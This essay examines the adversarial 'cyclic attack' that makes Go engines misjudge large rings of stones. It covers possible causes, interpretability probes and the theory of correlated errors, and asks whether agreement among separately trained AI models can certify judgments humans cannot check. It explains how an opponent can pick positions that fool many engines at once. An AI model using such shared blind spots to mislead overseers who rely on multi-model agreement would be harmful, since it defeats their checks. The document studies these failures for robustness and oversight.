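None of these announcements mentions rings. No one appears to have published a test of the 2026 transformers on ring positions, or a match between them and any of the adversaries. The same seems to be true of the convolutional networks that KataGo released after the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked. Tseng's team left out a larger type of network, introduced in May 2024, because supporting it would have required extra programming.

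A first test could run the new transformers and KataGo's last convolutional networks on the ring positions that Wu has posted. If the transformers did better, the reason could be the new architecture, the years of training with added ring positions, or a stronger network overall. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train both types of network on the same data, as Ju and colleagues did, and then retrain an adversary against each.

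A mistake by the new transformers would also be hard to interpret. The KataGo project uploaded the first ones before it switched self-play to them, so they presumably learned from games played by convolutional networks and could have picked up the mistake there. The engine by Tseng and colleagues is still the better test of whether a transformer makes this mistake on its own.

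## Why separately trained engines make the same mistake

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Minigo have separate weights and learned mostly from different games, yet all four misjudge rings. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that each engine could have its own reason, but they think a shared cause is more likely. The engines share at least three things that might produce the error: convolutional networks, self-play, and training games in which a large ring is almost never in danger. Wu's explanation relies on the convolutional networks and the training games.

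### Two ways to count liberties

Wu set out his explanation in 2023, in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Because a convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, the network has to count the liberties of a long chain of stones by passing partial counts along it, one step per layer. Suppose a stone receives a count of three from the stones to its east and has an empty point to its north. It can then pass a count of four to the stone on its west. Other channels can carry the counts that travel in other directions. (A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each point on the board. The KataGo network attacked in 2022 has 256 of them in each main layer.)

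Wu compares two rules that a network might learn for counting the empty points next to a group. The correct rule counts each point once. The other keeps a running sum, starting with the empty points next to one stone, then adding those next to each neighbouring stone of the same colour and continuing along the group without turning straight back. Where an empty point touches several stones, the rule subtracts a correction. The running sum is easier to compute because it doesn't require a record of the stones already counted.

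The two rules agree on a group that branches but never closes into a loop. For example, four black stones can form a T, with three in a row and one above the middle. The two end stones and the top stone each touch three empty points, and the middle stone touches one, for a total of ten. The two empty points in the angles of the T each touch two stones, so the correction subtracts two. This leaves a running sum of eight, which is the T's actual number of liberties.

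The eight-stone ring described earlier has thirteen liberties. Each corner stone touches two outside points. Each of the other four touches one outside point and the middle, which counts as a quarter of a liberty for each because all four share it. One lap of the ring therefore gives the correct total, 4 × 2 + 4 × 1.25 = 13. But the running sum can't detect when it has returned to its starting stone. If it starts at a corner, it begins with two liberties and continues in both directions. After eight steps, each branch has gone all the way round and added thirteen, for a total of 28. Every further lap adds another 26.

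| Group | Actual liberties | Running sum after 8 steps | After 16 steps | After 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stone T | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight-stone ring | 13 | 28 | 54 | 80 |

Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows links without marking the places it has already visited. The code works on tree-shaped structures but goes wrong when the links form a loop.

Wu doesn't expect networks to misjudge a ring as small as this one. A few layers are enough to cover the whole shape, and small rings around a single eye are so common that the network trains on many of them. Errors should start with rings too large for a few layers to cover, such as the ones in the attack.

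### Why training doesn't correct the rule

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, he recalls a notable case only every few years, and such cases usually make the Go news.

Games with a vulnerable ring have little effect on training, as a rough calculation shows. KataGo's value network receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual result. Suppose it gives the wrong winner a 99% chance throughout every game with such a ring. The penalty in those games is about 4.6, but if they make up one game in a thousand, they raise the average by less than 0.005. By comparison, guessing 50–50 in every game would give an average penalty of 0.69. A network has limited capacity, and almost any small improvement in ordinary positions would lower the average penalty more than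 a correct rule for rings.

KataGo's later training supports the idea that ring positions are rare in ordinary self-play. Two months after adding them to a tiny share of the self-play games, Wu saw that the network's predictions for many of these positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. If ordinary self-play had already included them about as often, the network should have learned from them earlier.

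Wu said he was more than 70% confident that the account is broadly right. He also wrote that he had no explicit confirmation that networks use the running sum.

### What happens when the ring is broken

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* expresses doubt that miscounting could fully explain the mistake, because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems where a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supported his view. KataGo handles those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. In his test positions, the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

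Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with even smaller changes. In one hand-built position, swapping the colours of two stones broke the ring but left the score, the best moves, and every group's status and liberty count unchanged. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently. This is strong evidence that the networks respond to the ring itself, because a network that counted liberties correctly should have evaluated the two boards similarly.

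Some details fit the simple version of the account less well. KataGo's precomputed inputs include low liberty counts, so the network doesn't have to compute those. KataGo also seems to misjudge some rings with a stone missing, even though a count that passed strictly from stone to stone would stop at the gap.

Both facts make more sense if the networks track what Wu calls fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. He suggests this in his comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network. A group with two liberties can have three fighting liberties if the opponent must first make a preparatory move. Expert players also think in these terms, and they often treat stones as connected before the stones touch. If so, the exact liberty counts in KataGo's input would be only part of what its network needs.

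Wu also thinks the networks miscount eyes in the same way, which would explain why KataGo is so confident. A group with many liberties may still die, depending on the groups around it, but a group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it. If a partial count of eyes goes round a ring twice, the network counts one eye as two and would probably rate the ring as permanently safe.

### Looking inside the networks

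Wang and colleagues compared the activations of KataGo's network, the numbers its layers compute, on three pairs of positions that differed only in whether the ring was complete. One pair used the position built by hand, one came from a game between a team member and KataGo, and one was based on a game by the adversary. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and they were the same channels in all three pairs. The difference was fainter in the third pair, where the ring was safe anyway. It vanished in a control pair in which the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone.

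On the same ring position, KataGo networks from before and after the training on ring positions were nearly identical up to about layer 11 and clearly different from about layer 21. At layer 26, the channels that had changed most were the ones that reacted to breaking the ring.

This shows where to look but not what the network computes there. Breaking the ring greatly changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, and those channels may simply carry that estimate. That would explain why they differ across the whole board, why the difference is smaller when the ring is safe, and why its sign depends on whose turn it is. Wang and colleagues note that the channels may not be the root cause, since the networks begin to diverge in earlier layers. A more direct test would be to copy one channel's activations from the position with the broken ring into the one with the complete ring and see whether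 that corrects the evaluation. To find double-counting, researchers would have to look in the earlier layers for a number that grows as it travels round a ring.

Similar methods have already worked on another Go pattern. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traces how Leela Zero detects the stones that let a group escape from a ladder, and finds that one channel very early in the network matters far more than any other. It also suggests looking for the liberty-counting mechanism behind the cyclic attack. Wu recommended starting with eyes, because a network only needs to count them up to two and an overcount should be easy to see.

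No one appears to have published such a study of the ring error in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work, *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), tests the outputs of a different kind of program, a language-based Go model. The model had to recognise atari, the state of a group with exactly one liberty left, in 1,000 pairs of positions where the same move gave atari in one position but not in the other. It classified both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered atari both times. It seems to respond to local signs that a group is short of liberties without reliably determining how many the group has. This isn't evidence about the ring error, but it is another case of a network learning a cue that usually accompanies the right answer instead of the exact rule.

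Leela Zero has a similar history. Its users found positions in which it failed to recognise that a large group was in atari. Wu concluded that such networks learn layers of heuristics that almost always work but have gaps in rare cases.

### Self-play and the missing sceptic

Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, which they named as a likely remaining cause after their transformer engine also lost to the cyclic attack. An engine in training plays only one opponent, which has the same strength and evaluates positions the same way, so it may have little incentive to explore.

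Training could reinforce a network's mistake about rings. If the network overestimates a ring's safety, the ring's owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the game enters the training data as evidence that the ring was safe. The random noise in KataGo's search is unlikely to break this pattern, because capturing a large ring takes a long series of moves, most of which look pointless until the end.

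Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on play that no opponent can exploit, but those proofs don't apply to real training runs, which cover only a tiny fraction of possible positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest training engines against many different strategies. If an engine trained that way still misjudged rings, the self-play explanation would be much weaker.

But the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained made the error without any self-play. It learned from the games of strong amateurs, who didn't misjudge rings as it did and were skilled enough to punish an undefended one. Presumably, large vulnerable rings hardly ever came up in those games, just as in self-play.

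In the 2023 discussion, one commenter argued that bad training and a bad network could reinforce each other. A network that cannot represent rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, lose to a ring in another corner, and forget how to avoid the first while learning to avoid the second. The nine rounds of attack and defence described earlier didn't quite follow this pattern, because the later networks usually still beat the earlier adversaries.

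### What the transformer engine rules out

The transformer engine also fails, so convolution is not a necessary cause, but it may still contribute. Ju and colleagues' mixed network did better than their purely convolutional one on both rings and ladders, with 80% accuracy on ladders compared with 59%. Ladders, like rings, depend on distant stones, so both results suggest that the short reach of convolutional layers makes the problem worse.

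Before building the transformer engine, Gleave's team trained convolutional networks whose layers each covered a larger area. Gleave reported that these did no better on rings, which is slight evidence against the idea that the error comes from layers covering too small an area. But the networks had learned from KataGo's old self-play games and could have picked up the error there.

| Network | Convolutional | Trained by self-play | Vulnerable rings rare in training | Misjudges rings |
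|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (2022), Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Minigo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tseng and colleagues' transformer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ju and colleagues' convolutional network | Yes | No | Presumably | Yes |
| Ju and colleagues' mixed network | Partly | No | Presumably | Less badly |
| KataGo after training on rings | Yes | Yes | Less so | Less often |

Neither convolution nor self-play is present in every network that fails. But every network in the table has at least one of them, so either might still be enough to cause the error. The table doesn't include a pure transformer trained only on human games. If such a network also misjudged rings, the scarcity of rings would be the most likely cause.

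Tseng and colleagues mention another possibility, that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. When two rules give the same answers on nearly all the training data, a network tends to learn whichever is easier for it. Wu's running sum would be one example, a wrong rule that convolution makes especially easy to learn. A transformer might have a similar problem. It can use information from any stone directly, but whether two distant stones belong to the same group depends on all the stones between them, so it may still have to work out the answer step by step. This is speculation, since no one has published an analysis of the transformer engine's activations, and that engine may misjudge rings for a different reason from KataGo's.

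The scarcity of rings can't be the whole explanation either. In the nine-round experiment, the networks played many games against adversaries that build rings and still didn't learn a general rule. Wu thinks networks carry over too little of what they know about ordinary fights. Training may also add exceptions to a network's old rule more easily than it replaces the rule. In that case, scarcity would explain how the error gets into a network, and the difficulty of replacing the rule would explain why the error is so hard to remove.

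### Different starting points, the same wrong rule

Training a second engine from new random weights changes which games it plays and the order in which it learns things, but the same rule still takes less computation and fails just as rarely. If those two facts decide what a network learns, then new starting weights, a separate team or separate code would give little protection against the same mistake.

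The direction of the errors supports this. Wu saw the same misjudgments in all four separately trained engines he tested. If the engines had simply learned nothing about rings, they might have erred in different directions, with some rating rings too safe and others too weak. The attack itself is weaker evidence on this point, because it can only succeed against an engine that overrates the safety of its rings.

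Lawrence Chan at first doubted that the attack transferred, but it later reminded him of attacks on image classifiers. Inputs designed to fool one classifier often fool others, and researchers have found that separately trained networks can develop similar internal features. He thought he should have considered those results before concluding that the problem was specific to KataGo.

### Do learners converge on natural concepts?

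The ring error also became part of a dispute about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same concepts because those concepts reflect real structure in what they study. Liberties seem like an ideal test of the hypothesis because the rules define them exactly and beginners learn them in minutes.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts the result as evidence against the hypothesis. Its author thought this evidence would be weak if KataGo had nearly the right concepts with one or two bugs, and much stronger if researchers could keep finding new errors however many they fixed. The later experiments look more like the second case, although most of the reliable attacks they produced are still variations on the ring.

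One commenter made the objection more precise. If all learners tend toward natural concepts, a learner shouldn't settle on one that is almost, but not quite, the natural one. KataGo seems to have settled on such a concept, a version of liberties that works in normal play but fails when an opponent exploits the difference. Another commenter replied that the network had almost learned the natural concept, and that training it to resist attacks would probably bring it closer.

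Wu answered that both concepts are simple. The set of distinct liberties is more elegant mathematically, while the running sum is easier to compute. Ordinary games contain so little evidence to distinguish them that a slight difference in ease can determine which one a network learns.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what "natural" means. If it means the concept people use, the engines are a counterexample. If it means the concept easiest to learn from the available games, several engines arriving at the running sum would support the hypothesis. But engines that converge for that reason would agree whether or not the concept was correct.

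## The probability theory of shared errors

If two separately trained engines each misjudge one position in 1,000, they will both misjudge the same position once in a million only if their errors are independent, because only then can their error rates be multiplied. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Their theory of when programs fail together also applies to engines.

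### Why separate training does not make errors independent

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined drawing programs at random from all those that a population of programmers might write. The Go equivalent of this pool of programs is the set of engines that one training process might produce from different random starting weights. Let q(x) be the share of those engines that misjudge position x.

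If we draw two engines separately and show both of them position x, each errs with probability q(x), whatever the other does. Both therefore err with probability q(x)². Averaged over all positions, weighted by how often each comes up, a single engine's error rate is E[q], and the rate at which two engines err together is

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

The probability that two separately trained engines both err on a random position is the square of the average error rate plus the variance of the error rate across positions. Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is positive unless every position is equally likely to fool an engine. Since some positions are harder than others, the engines will err together more often than independence predicts.

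Errors can be independent at each position but not overall. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent overall. Tails on one coin makes it more likely that the condition favours tails, and so that the other coin also landed tails. Similarly, one engine's error is evidence that the position is hard, and so that the other engine also made an error.

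The model assumes that the engines have nothing in common except the training process. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that even advocates of N-version programming might consider this an unattainable ideal. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo don't meet it, because Leela Zero trained on some of ELF's games. Such engines could err together even more often than the formula predicts.

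### An invented example

Suppose that one position in 1,000 has q = 0.9 and all the others have q = 0.0001. These numbers are invented, not estimates for any real engine. The error rates are

E[q] = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.1%

E[q²] = 0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.081%

| Number of engines | All wrong, if errors were independent | All wrong, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
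| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.081% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.073% |
| 5 | 1 in a million billion | 0.059% |

If one engine errs, the chance that the position is a hard one rises from 0.1% to 90%, so the chance that the other engine errs too rises from 0.1% to 81%. If the only possible verdicts are that Black or White is winning, two engines that are both wrong also agree, so their agreement cuts the error rate only from 0.1% to 0.081%.

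Majority voting helps even less. On a hard position, the majority vote is wrong 97% of the time with three engines and 99% with five. The overall error rate is 0.097% with three engines and 0.099% with five, and it approaches 0.1% as more engines are added.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that extra versions can make a majority less reliable when q is above one half on some inputs. Adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs and less likely on the others, so there may be a best number of versions. In one of their examples, it was seven.

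If q never exceeds one half, voting reduces the average error. In one case that Eckhardt and Lee worked through, q was at most 0.1, and voting among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut it more than 100,000-fold.

We can't tell from an engine's error rate which of these situations we are in. If q were 0.001 at every position, each engine would have the same 0.1% error rate as in the invented example, but the errors would be independent. To judge how strong the evidence from agreement is, we need to know how q varies between positions.

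### Two different training processes

KataGo and ELF OpenGo came from different training processes, so a position that is hard for one might be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to allow for this. If q_A and q_B are the chances that engines from processes A and B misjudge a position, the two err together with probability

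E[q_A × q_B] = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance is positive if the same positions tend to be hard for both processes, and negative if positions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. So two engines can, in principle, err together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

In the invented example, suppose that each process has its own set of hard positions, again one in 1,000. The joint error rate then depends on how far the sets overlap:

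| Share of A's hard positions that are also hard for B | Both wrong, per million positions |
|---|---|
| All | 810 |
| Half | 405 |
| 1% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1 |
| None | 0.2 |

Even partly different processes help a great deal. But to match independence, the two sets of hard positions can overlap no more than they would by chance, which here is one hard position in 1,000.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for data from two programming experiments. It was positive in one and negative in the other, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. They also warn against choosing a second process only because it is different. If its programs fail often enough across all inputs, they may still fail on many of the inputs where the first process's programs fail.

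In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% when the five programs came from at least two models. Failures also coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allowed.

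### When an opponent chooses the position

These averages apply only when hard positions come up as often as they do in ordinary use. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that test results from one environment can't predict reliability in another. An opponent who looks for an engine's mistakes creates a very different environment from ordinary play.

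In the invented example with one training process, an opponent who can pick the position will pick one with q = 0.9. Two engines then agree on the wrong verdict 81% of the time, and five do so 59% of the time. Bringing the chance of a unanimous wrong verdict below 10% would take 22 engines. The hard positions mattered little before only because they were rare, and their rarity doesn't help when the opponent chooses the position. Vulnerable rings, which the cyclic attack exploits, appear to be a real case of rare positions with high q.

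Using two training processes also gives less protection here. If the engines share 1% of their hard positions, they err together on only about eight in a million ordinary positions, but an opponent who knows one of the shared positions can make both engines agree on the wrong verdict 81% of the time. The protection holds only if the engines share no hard positions. The opponent's best choice then fools both with probability 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.009%.

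The relevant quantity against an opponent is therefore the highest value of q_A × q_B among the positions the opponent can bring about. This maximum can be high even when the average is low or the covariance is negative. In practice, the opponent must also find a position where the product is high and steer the game into it, which the adversary trained against KataGo rarely managed against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

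### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first rigorous test of the independence that researchers had assumed in N-version programming. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

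The programs were individually very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07% and six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 cases, and eight failed on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs failed independently. The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

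Knight and Leveson's counts can also be used to estimate E[q²]. Averaged over all 351 pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million, compared with the 0.5 expected from squaring the average failure rate. When one program failed, another failed on the same case about 1.8% of the time, or 26 times as often as usual. This dependence is strong, but 1.8% is far below the 81% in the invented example. Comparing two of these programs would have exposed about 98% of either one's failures.

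About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and programs from both universities shared them.

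Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs were casual classroom work with too little testing, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. They conjectured that a more rigorous development process would also have eliminated most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs.

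In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. Their strongest answer was a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. That experiment used a development method close to the one the critics preferred, and one of the critics was on the team.

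Majority votes among three of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on an average of 0.004% of cases, compared with 0.07% for single programs, and they did not conclude that redundancy was useless. Littlewood and colleagues add that the failure rate varied widely between groups of three, and that some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests, and 27 of them never failed in the main test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Across all possible groups of three, majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

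Most of that improvement came from removing unusual errors. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Shared errors were much harder to remove. About 32% of the groups still failed on some cases. By my calculation from the published figures, those groups averaged 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419.

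The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Like the running sum that Wu suspects in Go engines, this shortcut often gives the right answer, and several programs used it separately.

### Juries that share their evidence

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. If jurors err independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a jury of three and 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

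Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors all see the same body of evidence, and that their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. The evidence may mislead even someone who interprets it perfectly. For example, a forged document could convince every careful juror.

Dietrich and List proved that in their model, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in 5% of cases, even an enormous jury will be right only 95% of the time, because extra jurors can cancel out one another's mistakes in interpreting the evidence but add no new evidence.

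The parallel with Go is imperfect because the board contains all the information needed to work out the right verdict and would never mislead a perfect player. The engines' training games are a closer match for the jury's evidence, because they lack the vulnerable rings and training more engines on similar games won't supply them.

Condorcet's theorem is also difficult to apply to hard positions. A set of slides, *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, proposes a weaker condition, under which voters are independent given the problem they are deciding. Eckhardt and Lee assume the same about programs given a particular input. But under this condition, the majority converges on the truth only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong on that particular problem.

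In the invented example, each engine is right on 99.9% of positions overall but on only 10% of the hard ones. Across all positions, the engines are competent, but their verdicts are not independent. On any one hard position, their verdicts are independent, but each engine is usually wrong, so a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong verdict. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between competence and independence.

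### Estimating errors from disagreement

We can count how often two engines disagree without knowing which is right. For some neural networks, we can also use the rate of disagreement to estimate how often they are wrong.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights or the order in which they saw the pictures. The researchers then counted how often the two labeled new pictures differently.

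If two networks each have an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero, if they make identical errors, to 2ε, if they never err on the same picture. In practice, ε was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, even though the networks had learned from the same pictures.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group. This means that in the cases where, say, 90% of all the networks the training process could produce choose a particular label, that label is right 90% of the time. The same must hold for every other percentage.

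With only two possible verdicts, we can write the disagreement rate in terms of q:

disagreement = 2 × E[q(1 − q)] = 2 × (E[q] − E[q²])

The rate at which two engines disagree equals the error rate E[q] only if E[q²] is half of E[q]. This means that when one engine errs, the other makes the same error exactly half the time.

In the invented example, each engine has an error rate of 0.1%, and when the first engine errs, the second makes the same error 81% of the time. The disagreement rate is therefore 2 × (0.1% − 0.081%), or about 0.038%. Using it to estimate each engine's error rate would give a figure more than 60% too low.

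Calibration fails on the hard positions, where 90% of the engines choose the same wrong verdict. Calibration would require a verdict with that much support to be right 90% of the time. If an opponent supplied only such positions, two engines would disagree on 18% of them, although each would be wrong on 90%. If every engine made the same mistake, they would never disagree.

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on pictures in a different style from those they had trained on, such as sketches instead of photographs. Disagreement still roughly matched the error rate for many combinations of styles, but not all. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate matters most. They also pointed out that checking calibration on a new kind of data requires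 knowing the right answers.

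## Whether agreement can certify a judgment humans cannot check

Suppose KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all evaluate a position as won for Black. Someone who can't check the position might conclude that the engines are strong players, that they rarely misjudge positions like this one, or that Black is winning. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and only the last would certify their evaluation.

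### What agreement would have to establish

We know the engines are strong on average from their match results, such as ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals, not from their agreement. The rules determine who won, so match results are evidence of strength even when no spectator can judge the moves. Agreement alone would be poor evidence, because two beginners with the same teacher may also agree most of the time.

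To show that engines have a low error rate on some kind of position, someone has to define that kind and check a sample of it. The rate can be very different from the engines' overall error rate. All four engines that Wu tested play superhuman Go, but they badly misjudged his rings. A random sample of games could easily miss this. If one game in 1,000 has a vulnerable ring, which is Wu's upper estimate, a random sample of 1,000 games has about a 37% chance of including none. The sample would need about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

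A measured error rate still doesn't settle whether a particular verdict is right, because every position belongs to many kinds, and engines' error rates differ between them. A position from the cyclic attack is a middle-game position with one player far ahead, and engines nearly always judge those correctly. It also contains a large ring that lacks two eyes, a feature that often leads them to the wrong verdict. Someone who has never heard of the ring problem would rely on the lower error rate.

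An engine's own confidence doesn't help certify its judgment. Wang and colleagues found that when KataGo lost to the adversary, it typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. A second engine with the same weakness would have given an equally high estimate.

### What disagreement is good for

The case for consulting several engines rests largely on the times they disagree. With perfect play, each position has one correct result. If one engine confidently evaluates a position as won for Black and another as won for White, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody needs to know the right answer to see it. (Estimates of 55% and 45% don't conflict in this way, since both engines may simply be unsure.)

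*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software migration in which language models translated parts of a program. One wrong translation had already been accepted when a second model, tried only to save money, produced a different result. According to the paper, agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness because they share training data and tendencies, while disagreement is strong evidence that something should be checked.

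*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures disagreement between models by having a second model read the first model's answer and calculate how improbable its wording is. A very improbable answer gets a warning, and a system could then withhold it. The method can catch mistakes that the first model makes with full confidence, and it needs no answer key.

KataGo's opening books for the 9×9 board show what disagreement can reveal in Go. The books store evaluations of millions of positions reachable from the start of a game. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the post announcing a new version, compares it with the 2024 version. The new files are about 70% larger. Most lines that the old book rated as draws kept that rating, and the evaluations of most inferior moves shifted closer to a certain win or a certain loss.

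Some evaluations changed much more. One move that had looked clearly inferior in 2024 became a possible, though fragile, draw. Many positions flipped from winning to losing, all apparently deep in the opening books. The post's author knew of no major opening line that had flipped, and of no main line confidently judged a draw that had been refuted.

For every flipped position, one of the two books must be wrong, though not necessarily the older one. To find out why they differ, the post suggests playing on from the disputed position, with the book that has the higher estimate for Black supplying Black's moves and the other supplying White's. Eventually the game reaches the tactic on which the books disagree. A person may then be able to judge a sequence of moves instead of two conflicting percentages.

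The method works only where the books disagree. Both books come from KataGo, so the stability of the main lines is weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained engines would be. The 9×9 board is also too small for the cyclic attack.

Combining verdicts can also cancel out individual quirks. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven language models judged whether the final answers in 400 conversations matched the reference answers. Their majority verdict matched that of human annotators 96.0% of the time, versus 92.5% for the best single judge. The eleven were unanimous in only 27.8% of the conversations, so there were many separate mistakes for the vote to correct. But people could do this task, which is how the researchers knew that the majority was usually right.

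*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a similar case for problems with definite answers. It compares taking the most common answer from a panel of separately trained models with asking one model repeatedly and with having one model score the candidate answers. Consensus can outperform even models trained to score the individual steps of a solution. According to the study's analysis, the decisive condition is that the panel's errors are not strongly correlated.

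### Errors that no one on the panel flags

Wu's rings fail this condition. The four engines agreed on them, so anyone who compared the verdicts might well have stopped looking. No one has measured how often this happens on ordinary Go positions, but measurements exist for language models, because public leaderboards record many models' answers to the same questions along with the correct ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two such leaderboards. One had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time, but the models' choices matched 60% of the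 time on average. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company, or built on the same base architecture, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for these connections. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the leaderboard, and comparing the two models' answers would have exposed almost none of the errors on them.

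Random choice is too low a baseline for how often models should match on wrong answers, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures, because models that answer such a question correctly appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a question that every model answered with D although the key said B. The study compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that they gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. This evidence is weak, because one comparison had only 12 questions that both models got wrong and its result was not statistically significant.

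Even a large panel of models can agree unanimously on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Such strong agreement on a wrong answer is rare, but someone who saw only the votes could not have known that the answer was wrong.

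Shared mistakes also limit how much voting helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports a similar result on different tasks.

| Study | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
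| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *Learning to Trust the Crowd* | 52.2% | 55.6% |
| *Composition, Not Conversation* | 96.0% | 92.5% |

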